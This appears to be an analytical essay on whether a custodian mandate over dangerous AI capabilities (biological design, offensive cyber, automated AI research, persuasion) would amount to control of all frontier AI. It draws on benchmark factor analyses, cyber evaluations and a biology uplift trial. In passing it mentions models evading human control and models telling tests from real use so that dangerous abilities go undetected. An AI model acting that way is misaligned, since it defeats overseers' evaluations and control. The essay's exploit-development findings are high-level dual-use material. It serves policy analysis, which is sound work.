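# Whether a mandate over dangerous AI capabilities becomes control of all frontier AI

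## The claim that guarding a few AI capabilities means controlling all frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. The same model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and draft a speech, and some of its abilities may be dangerous. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, which summarises a white paper, gives examples of abilities that would threaten public safety: designing chemical weapons, exploiting vulnerabilities in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale and evading human control.

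Some proposals would give a single public or private body, called a custodian, sole or final authority over only the most dangerous AI capabilities. Under this narrow mandate, everyone else could still develop AI for other purposes. The objection is that the same models have both the dangerous and the useful capabilities, so the custodian could do its job only by controlling all frontier AI. If that is right, legislators who vote for control of a few capabilities would end up giving the custodian control of the whole frontier AI industry.

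### How developers make and release a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build an AI model in stages. They first collect and clean an immense amount of data from across the internet, and may filter out material they consider dangerous. In pretraining, they feed this data to the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, which are called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

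Developers then sharpen particular skills through post-training. They fine-tune the model on smaller, selected datasets, such as a collection of radiological images, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as web access tools, a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests.

Most leading companies release their models as hosted services. The weights stay on machines the company controls, and users send requests that the company can screen, log or refuse. With an open-weight release, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Developers cannot recall open weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and the model may run on a computer that nobody monitors. A company can also keep a model for its own staff. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating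 AI*, argued that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

A custodian could therefore step in at four points:

- inputs, chiefly the chips and data that a developer needs before training starts;
- training, where a supervisor could test the model at intervals and stop the run;
- weights, meaning who holds the file, how well they guard it and whether they may publish it;
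- use, meaning who may ask the finished model for what, and which tools they may connect to it.

Control gets harder further down this list. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A custodian of chips or training deals with a small number of large sites, but once a dangerous model exists, it may have to watch small clusters as well.

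However, early control can miss abilities that a model gains after its developer has finished training it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, catalogue the ways people add such abilities, which include letting the model compute for longer on each problem, building it into a system with tools, and combining it with restricted material such as classified data. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for instance, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw. Testing the language model alone could easily miss an ability of that kind.

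### The four capabilities and the case for a single custodian

Four capabilities are the usual candidates for custody. Biological design is the ability to help someone make or improve a pathogen or toxin that could cause mass casualties. Offensive cyber is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and break into them with little or no human help. Automated AI research is the ability to do the scientific and engineering work that produces more capable AI. Mass persuasion is the ability to shift the beliefs of large numbers of people, for example to manipulate an election.

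Companies agree more on three of these capabilities than on the fourth. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that they most often covered biological weapons, cyberoffence and automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation or persuasion. A custodian responsible for all four would, from the start, be guarding one capability that most of the industry does not track as a severe risk.

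The security argument for a single custodian is that each additional organisation with the means to cause a catastrophe could misuse it or have it stolen, and gives the others another rival to outrun. Similar reasoning lay behind the American plan of 1946 to place dangerous atomic work under an international authority. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought argues that a monopoly would reduce racing, make the model weights easier to secure and give the developer room to slow down at dangerous moments. It lists the concentration and abuse of power, and less innovation, as drawbacks.

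Those drawbacks grow with the breadth of the monopoly, which is one reason to keep it narrow. A companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, gives others. A ban on all frontier work outside one project would also stop AI that helps societies cope with AI, such as systems for forecasting, policy analysis or finding treaties that benefit both sides. Under a narrow ban, companies could still do advanced research and profit from it, so they would resist less. Countries outside the project would get many of the benefits of AI, so they would have less reason to race. These advantages all depend on the mandate staying narrow in practice, so the collapse argument threatens the whole case for a narrow mandate.

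### Who has proposed what

A custodian can have three degrees of control over frontier AI. The weakest is inspection, in which the custodian sees every frontier model. The next is approval, in which nobody may build a frontier model without the custodian's licence. The strongest is exclusive operation, in which only the custodian may build and run frontier models.

Most published plans for custody are broad. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) wanted a single secure facility to be the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Specialised models could still be developed elsewhere, but the plan is broad because the consortium's monopoly would start at a set amount of training computation, whatever the resulting model could do. They suggested 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an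 IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gentler way to reach a similar result. A US-led allied partnership would get the most advanced chips first and gradually take in the largest training runs. The paper concedes that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one.

Some American proposals are also broad. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for outright public ownership. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government less control. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models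 that the government deems too dangerous, without taking over their operation. The voluntary pre-release review of cyber-capable models that President Trump ordered in June 2026 involves even less control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central control in general and describes calls for it as the latest case of a demand that has followed every major technological revolution.

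The clearest narrow proposal is Forethought's companion note, published as work in progress. It would give an international project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a computing threshold and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. The list doesn't include persuasion, and it includes offensive cyber only if that counts as a catastrophic technology.

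Forethought offers two ways to enforce the rule. The first is a permit system, in which companies need permission for any training run above the threshold and get it if they are trustworthy, accept oversight and promise not to improve the automation of AI research. The second requires no permit but makes it a crime to build the prohibited kind of system. Forethought considers the permit system more restrictive and the criminal ban riskier. The permit system already requires approval, in the sense above, for every large training run.

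Forethought's fuller plan, "Intelsat for AGI", shows how easily the scope can shift between one project running all frontier training and licensing aimed at one capability. In the summary, member countries agree to "ban all frontier training runs outside of the project". In the detailed version, they agree only to stop training frontier models for AI research outside it. In the draft treaty at the end, they may train models above 10^27 FLOP (a threshold a thousand times higher than MAGIC's) if the project approves and can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

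### The collapse argument

For any one of the four capabilities, the argument runs as follows:

1. The capability arises in general-purpose models.
2. Developers cannot reliably remove it from those models or withhold it from the people who use them.
3. Nobody can block the harm outside the model, for instance by controlling materials or protecting targets.
4. Nobody can tell which training runs will produce the capability without examining them all.
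5. Therefore the custodian must control all frontier models.

The argument depends on all four premises. Refuting one of them for biological design defeats the argument for that capability, but may not affect the argument about persuasion.

Everyday uses of AI support premise 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems which write working code also help people write malware, and that systems which summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Developers could put dangerous skills into specialised models and let the custodian keep those, but premise 1 would fail only if general models also lacked the skills or could do without them. A specialised model for designing proteins shows only that the skill can exist apart from a general model.

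Data filtering, unlearning (altering a trained model to remove knowledge) and screening of requests on hosted services are all replies to premise 2. On unlearning, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that current methods can make models safer but sacrifice some beneficial uses, and that making the methods robust is a persistent challenge. Forethought acknowledges a related risk to its own plan, which is that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. What counts as "reliably" depends on the crime. A barrier that stops 99 attempts in 100 may be good enough against a crime that takes many successes to do serious harm, but useless if a single success is enough.

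Premise 3 concerns what a person needs, besides an AI model, to do harm. Someone with a recipe for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and skill, and an intruder needs a system with an unpatched flaw. Anyone who proposes guarding these things instead of the model rejects premise 3. How much protection they give is uncertain even for biology, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back.

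Premise 4 extends the argument from dangerous models to all models, and two findings in the same report support it. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected. Keep the Future Human, which argues for stopping short of superintelligence, extends this reasoning to a limit on computing power. It considers limiting the capabilities of complex, unpredictable software worldwide virtually impossible, and computing power much easier to control. A computing limit applies to every large training run, including harmless ones.

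The usual reply to premise 4 is to sort training runs by size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computing power to pick out potentially risky models, whose developers must then notify a regulator and may face tests and risk assessments. Ignoring small runs helps universities and most companies, but the mandate would still cover almost all frontier models, because they come from the largest runs. Forethought accepts premise 4 but argues that the burden is bearable. It says that few companies can afford such runs, so a supervisor could audit each model throughout training or place staff inside the company. It adds that the law would not have to define the forbidden capability exactly, just as the law on financial fraud does not list every way to commit it.

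### How much control the premises support

If all four premises hold for some capability, the custodian must inspect every frontier training run. The word in step 5 is "control", but degrees of control higher than inspection need further premises.

The argument for requiring approval of training runs depends on the premise that finding a dangerous capability after training is too late. Barnett argues that it is, because weights are easy to copy, so a government could not prove to its rivals that no copies of a dangerous model remained, even if none did. A custodian who accepts this will want to refuse a training run or halt it before the model is finished.

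The case for exclusive operation assumes that a licensed company under close supervision would still leak the model, misuse it or lose control of it. Hausenloy and colleagues come close to this when they argue that advanced AI could improve rapidly during training, so only constant oversight in one central facility is enough. Forethought expects licensed companies to comply because evasion would probably fail, the penalties could include prison and lawful AI would still earn large profits. Neither view has been tested, because no government has yet run such a regime.

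The three degrees are closer in practice than in law. Barnett, who wants governments to preserve the option of a halt, observes that steering or slowing AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as stopping it. An inspectorate that can see all large training runs has most of what it would need to license them. Barnett limits the point to governments that want high assurance; a regime that relied on legal liability or on companies' own reports would need much less infrastructure.

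Exclusive operation can also come about without any distrust of companies. Suppose the law reserves to the custodian every model that has a certain capability, and inspectors then find that every model above a certain level of general capability has it. The custodian must take all of those models, even though its mandate names only one capability. Whether this happens depends on how closely that capability correlates with general capability.

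## How closely dangerous capabilities track general capability

Researchers estimate how closely abilities rise together by comparing many models' scores on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. The results support premise 1 of the collapse argument, that dangerous capabilities arise in general-purpose models. They are much less informative about premise 2, that nobody can remove or withhold those capabilities.

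### Reducing a table of scores to one factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe the usual steps in *Safetywashing*. They rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so that every benchmark counts equally. They then use principal component analysis to find the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance, and later components follow the same pattern. The first component would capture all of the variance if the benchmarks all measured the same thing perfectly, but only a small share if they had nothing in common.

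A related method, factor analysis, assumes that each score has three parts:

score = loading × general factor + specific part + noise

The general factor is one number per model, the same across all benchmarks. The loading is one number per benchmark that sets how strongly the general factor affects the score. The specific part is any ability at the task beyond what the model's general level predicts, and noise is the effect of chance, such as lucky guesses.

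If the scores and the general factor each have a variance of 1, and the three parts are uncorrelated, the loading equals the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variance in scores that the factor explains. For example, if a test of hacking skill has a correlation of 0.8 with the general factor, the factor explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance, and specific ability and noise account for the other 36%.

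That 36% of the variance means a model's hacking score typically differs from the predicted score by 0.6 standard deviations, since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance (√0.36 = 0.6). Suppose the custodian must take every model that scores more than one standard deviation above average on the hacking test, and that scores follow a bell curve. A model of average general capability has about a 5% chance of exceeding that threshold. The chance is about 37% for a model one standard deviation above average in general capability, and 84% for a model two above. A custodian who looked only at general capability would therefore take some models below the threshold and miss some above it.

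### What the benchmark data show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how it works. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

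Ho and colleagues gave each model a single number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the score follows an S-shaped curve on either side. The researchers chose the values that best fit 1,324 known scores from 179 models, which lets them compare two models that never took the same test. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the capability number explained 81% of the variance on average. The researchers acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model and say they chose it for simplicity.

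The index assumes a general factor, so testing for one requires a different method. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied component analysis to the index's underlying data. The first component captured about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The second component was only slightly larger than the components of random data. Models tended to score higher on it if they were good at long computer tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. The remaining components were consistent with noise.

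Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. But correlations between individual benchmarks and the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, even though the index includes those benchmarks. At 0.46, the index explains only about a fifth of the variance, so a custodian cannot assume that the average holds for any particular capability.

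Other researchers have found a larger first component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% using a leaderboard from July 2026. The analyses use different benchmarks and treat missing scores differently, so the gap between these figures and Epoch AI's half is hard to interpret.

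The general factor may be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies starting to specialise. But each figure is based on only seven models, and the data did not confirm a second factor.

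Krakauer also reports that after removing the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, and interprets this as a trade-off between skills. Much of this pattern is an arithmetic result of removing the factor. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24. The result is therefore poor evidence that a developer who improves one skill must sacrifice another.

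### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Most of these benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and science. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which describes a separate index for them.

Ren and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the link for dangerous knowledge. They calculated general capability scores for a group of chat models from twelve ordinary benchmarks and compared them with the models' scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. The correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (They appear as negative numbers in the paper, where more hazardous knowledge counts as less safety.) The general capability score thus accounted for roughly 77%, 66% and 74% of the variance.

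These figures are high but normal for a benchmark. If two benchmarks share only the general factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, which implies a typical loading of about √0.675 = 0.82. Hazardous knowledge was therefore about as closely tied to general capability as any other knowledge. Some properties behaved differently. For example, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) was somewhat lower in more capable models.

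These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested, which included Llama-3 70B and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, were far weaker than those of 2026. The questions also tested knowledge, and a model that can explain how an attack works may still be unable to carry one out.

### How the choice of models and benchmarks changes the result

The correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models are included. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared a benchmark of competition mathematics with one of multi-step reasoning. The correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size. Larger models tend to be better at both tasks, so a sample that mixes large and small models can show a positive correlation even where models of similar size show a negative one.

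Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, likewise concluded that the dominant factor in such data appears to be a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, correcting for size reduced the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu also corrected for release date, because developers rarely publish the size of frontier models. After that correction, the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall. Krakauer's correction for date also left a strong general factor, with 77% of the variance. Size and date explain part of the general factor, but probably not all of it.

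A table of models spanning many years helps the custodian predict whether the next generation will have a dangerous capability that the last one lacked. To find out which of today's frontier models have it, the custodian needs a table of models with similar sizes and dates, where the correlation between dangerous and general capability is usually lower.

Such a table will also cover few models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten. It calculates that even with fifteen, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so a true correlation of zero could easily be measured as 0.3. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which covers 133 benchmarks, found that some high correlations between unrelated categories arose only because of which models happened to have been tested on both.

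The choice of benchmarks also affects the size of the first component. Sha and Zhao found that a popular leaderboard with six benchmarks behaved as if it had about two, and that two of the six ranked models almost identically. Near-duplicates like these make the component larger but don't show that different abilities rise together.

To test what a single factor misses, Zhu predicted models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on others. For benchmarks based on paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Under a different prediction method, the simple average did better than the three factors. General capability therefore predicted these scores well, and the extra factors added little.

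### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's component analysis proposes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so developers can't improve a model at one task without improving it at the others. In a "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated and developers must pay for each one separately, for example by buying training data. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

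In a deep world, where dangerous capabilities rise with general capability, a company that builds a better legal assistant also makes it better at hacking, whether it wants to or not. A custodian with exclusive rights over hacking would then have rights over every sufficiently advanced model. But the custodian could identify the dangerous models from ordinary benchmark scores.

If dangerous capabilities are only contingently linked to general capability, a dangerous skill needs its own inputs, such as virology data or simulated networks to practise breaking into. A custodian could control those inputs and let companies improve everything else. However, general scores would be a poor guide to danger. A small company could pay to develop the dangerous skill alone, and its model would have an unremarkable score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The custodian might need less power over frontier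 models but have to watch more models outside the frontier.

There is evidence for both explanations. Epoch AI considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that no model led in every category in mid-2026. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 80.0% on a test of coding in large software projects, against 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper argues that developers create such differences deliberately.

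On the other side, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that AI systems have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably never trained them on. They also write software nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But Epoch AI treats the cause of the correlations as an open question.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) complicates the contingent view. When each model received some training on a task before being tested, two mathematics benchmarks that had ranked the models differently agreed much more closely. Part of what looks like a specific weakness may therefore be lack of practice. If a model's hacking score is lower than expected from its general capability, a little fine-tuning might close the gap, so the custodian should not treat the 36% in the earlier example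 as a margin of safety.

The real world is probably somewhere between the two. Even if the link between dangerous and general capabilities is mostly contingent, a dangerous skill that needs the same training as a skill customers pay for will reach most frontier models.

### Why correlation cannot show that a capability is inseparable

A correlation of 0.95 between hacking and general capability would describe only the models that developers chose to build. If none of them tried to build a frontier model that was good at everything except hacking, the correlation cannot show whether such a model is possible. Pupils who do well in French also tend to do well in mathematics, but a school could stop teaching French and still teach mathematics. Zhu acknowledges a similar limit in studying release dates, since a leaderboard cannot show how the same model would have scored under other conditions.

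A low correlation also does not prove that a dangerous capability can be separated from general capability. All frontier models read English well, so differences in reading ability among them are small and may correlate with almost nothing. But a model that could not read English would fail most of the benchmarks.

To measure how far a dangerous ability can be separated from general capability, researchers have to remove it from one model and compare that model with an otherwise identical one. For example, they can train two models in the same way but filter the relevant material out of one's training data, or take two copies of a trained model and apply unlearning to one. They then test both models on the dangerous ability, closely related skills and general tasks.

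Suppose removing a model's hacking ability cuts its score on a hacking test from 70% to 20%, but its score on ordinary coding only from 80% to 79%. Hacking would then be largely separable from coding in that model, however strongly the two correlate across models. If the coding score fell to 50%, the loss would be too large for most developers to accept.

Researchers need to test related skills individually because an average can hide damage to one of them. A model that had lost its knowledge of virology might score almost the same on an index of 41 benchmarks but be useless to a vaccine researcher. Researchers should also try to restore the lost ability through fine-tuning, because an ability that comes back after brief training was only suppressed.

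One removal that survives these tests is enough to show that an ability is separable in the model tested, but a failed attempt does not show that it is inseparable, because a better method might work.

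## Cyberattack, biological design, AI research and persuasion compared

The four dangerous capabilities depend to different degrees on ordinary skills that customers want and on special inputs, such as datasets or practice exercises, that a custodian could control. That mix largely determines how separable each capability is.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

An attacker trying to break into a computer system first looks for a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it misbehave. They then develop an exploit, an input or program that uses the mistake to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own code. Taking over a company's whole network can require dozens of further steps, such as scouting the network and moving between machines.

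In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better at finding software vulnerabilities than earlier ones. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company placed the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and asked it in one short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where mistakes might be, ran the program to check and wrote a report with a demonstration. It found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known mainly for its security.

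The biggest improvement was in writing exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In another test, they ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

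Much of this is ordinary software work. A programmer who reviews a colleague's code also looks for unsafe assumptions, runs the program to test a suspicion and writes up the bug. Exploit development is more specialised because it aims to defeat a program's protections, but defenders need it too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly attributes Mythos Preview's low false-alarm rate to its skill with exploits, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

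Epoch AI also measured the size of the jump by combining about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index and fitting a trend to models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI judged Mythos 5, released in June 2026, only modestly better than the preview.

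The benchmarks in the index mostly measure exploit development. Epoch AI had to rely on less direct evidence of how well models find flaws, because models had already reached the top of the available benchmarks. The number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for companies to search their own software, so the rise may reflect more searching as well as a better model.

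Other evidence suggests that earlier models could already find many flaws. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so this does not show that the small models match Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

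A custodian of frontier models would therefore have had little chance of confining the ability to find flaws. Exploit development was more concentrated in the spring of 2026, and it also worried Anthropic most. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that their main concern was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one.

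A whole cyberattack requires planning and persistence as well as individual skills. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested individual skills and long attacks separately. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any of these puzzles before April 2025.

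For the long test, AISI built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computation per attempt. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

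Customers of every kind of AI agent pay for its ability to work through a long task without help. A developer who removed this ability to prevent network attacks would lose much of the model's commercial value.

### The dispute over where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made the model better at both exploiting and patching vulnerabilities.

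The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a different explanation soon after the announcement. He suspects that Anthropic included many hacking exercises in the reinforcement learning stage, and that these produced most of the gain. He calls the idea highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

Millidge first argues that hacking is almost ideal for reinforcement learning. A computer can easily check whether an attack worked, developers can practise on a vast range of free software, and Anthropic already had the practice environments it used to train coding agents. It had also been testing its models' hacking skills for safety reasons, and could have turned those tests into training exercises with little effort.

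His second argument is based on the pattern of scores, which he reads as showing that Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things. He expects a larger pretraining run to produce broad but modest gains, so an unusually large gain in one skill suggests that somebody trained for it. Gary Marcus, a critic quoted in Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, similarly complained that the model was no better at biology than its predecessor and was "tuned to particular things".

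The uneven scores fit Anthropic's explanation too. Hacking depends heavily on coding and autonomy, so a general improvement in those would raise hacking scores more than biology scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also reports a striking leap on many benchmarks, not only those for security.

Differences between versions of the model provide some evidence that post-training mattered. According to Epoch AI, an early internal version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. AISI saw a similar change. In its first tests, the model failed on a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, but ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that in later tests it completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. The versions probably share the same pretraining,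 and if they do, the gain came afterwards. That would support Millidge's emphasis on post-training, but the exercises that produced the gain could have been ordinary coding tasks.

Anthropic's researchers are better placed than an outsider to know whether the company set out to train a model to hack. But their statement doesn't rule out heavy training on related tasks. A model that practises finding bugs, fixing them and checking the fixes is learning much of what an attacker needs, even if nobody calls it security training, so the two explanations may be closer than they first appear.

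They still have different consequences for a custodian. Under Anthropic's explanation, hacking belongs to the "deep" world and separability is low, because a company cannot build an excellent coding model without also building a capable hacking model.

Millidge's explanation is closer to the "contingent" world, in which a company could leave out the hacking exercises and lose little else. But he also argues that others can recreate the exercises with little computing power, and that ordinary coding skill is enough for a model to start learning from them. He expects existing open models to reach a similar level within about a year. A custodian would then have to stop people from adding the missing skill to models that anyone can download.

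A developer could settle much of the dispute by training two copies of the same pretrained model on the same coding exercises and adding hacking exercises for only one. If the copy trained without hacking exercises did nearly as well on AISI's simulated networks, Anthropic's explanation would be right.

### Biological design: advice and specialised tools

AI can help with biological design in two ways. General language models give advice, for example by explaining papers, suggesting laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. Specialised biological design tools generate designs for molecules, such as a protein meant to attach to a particular target. Someone trying to recreate a known virus mainly needs advice, while someone trying to make a new or altered one may also need a design tool.

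The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the main measures of advice. Its questions may have several correct answers, and the model must select all of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting, but that the Virology Capabilities Test and similar benchmarks measure factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer. A high score does not show that a model can guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

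Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a type commonly used in gene therapy. Half of the participants could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received guidance from a person.

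Access to the models made no clear difference to the main outcome. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

The participants' partial progress suggests a modest benefit. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also consistent with no effect.

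One explanation for these results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people acquire only by practice. If so, a better chatbot might not help a beginner much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one case, a model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. So part of the barrier in 2025 was the quality of the models, which has since improved. The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but a custodian should not rely on it to judge those of late 2026.

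Most of the skills in the trial are ordinary. Laboratories that work on cancer or vaccines also grow cells, copy genes and measure genetic material. AI companies are trying to make their models better at helping these laboratories, and the same help would be useful to someone growing a dangerous virus. In November 2026 OpenAI published a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that models need to cope with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations to speed up research on disease.

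Some computational biology also requires programming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied how much language models help beginners with eight biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, but the coding and agentic tasks required Python experience, so 47 other people did those. A model that writes good software can do the programming for people who lack that skill.

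Dangerous capabilities are easier to separate from useful ones in biology than in hacking, because some biological knowledge is dangerous in a way that general laboratory skill is not. A cancer researcher often needs advice on keeping cells alive but rarely needs to know which changes would make a particular virus spread more easily. An AI developer could in principle withhold the information on the virus and still provide the advice on cells. Vaccine developers and others who study dangerous pathogens for good reasons would lose the most.

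Specialised design tools look even easier to control because they are separate pieces of software. *No. 024* (Torres, 2026) describes a recent example, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a model for biochemistry, genomics and chemistry offered inside ChatGPT. A custodian could license such a model without regulating a general one.

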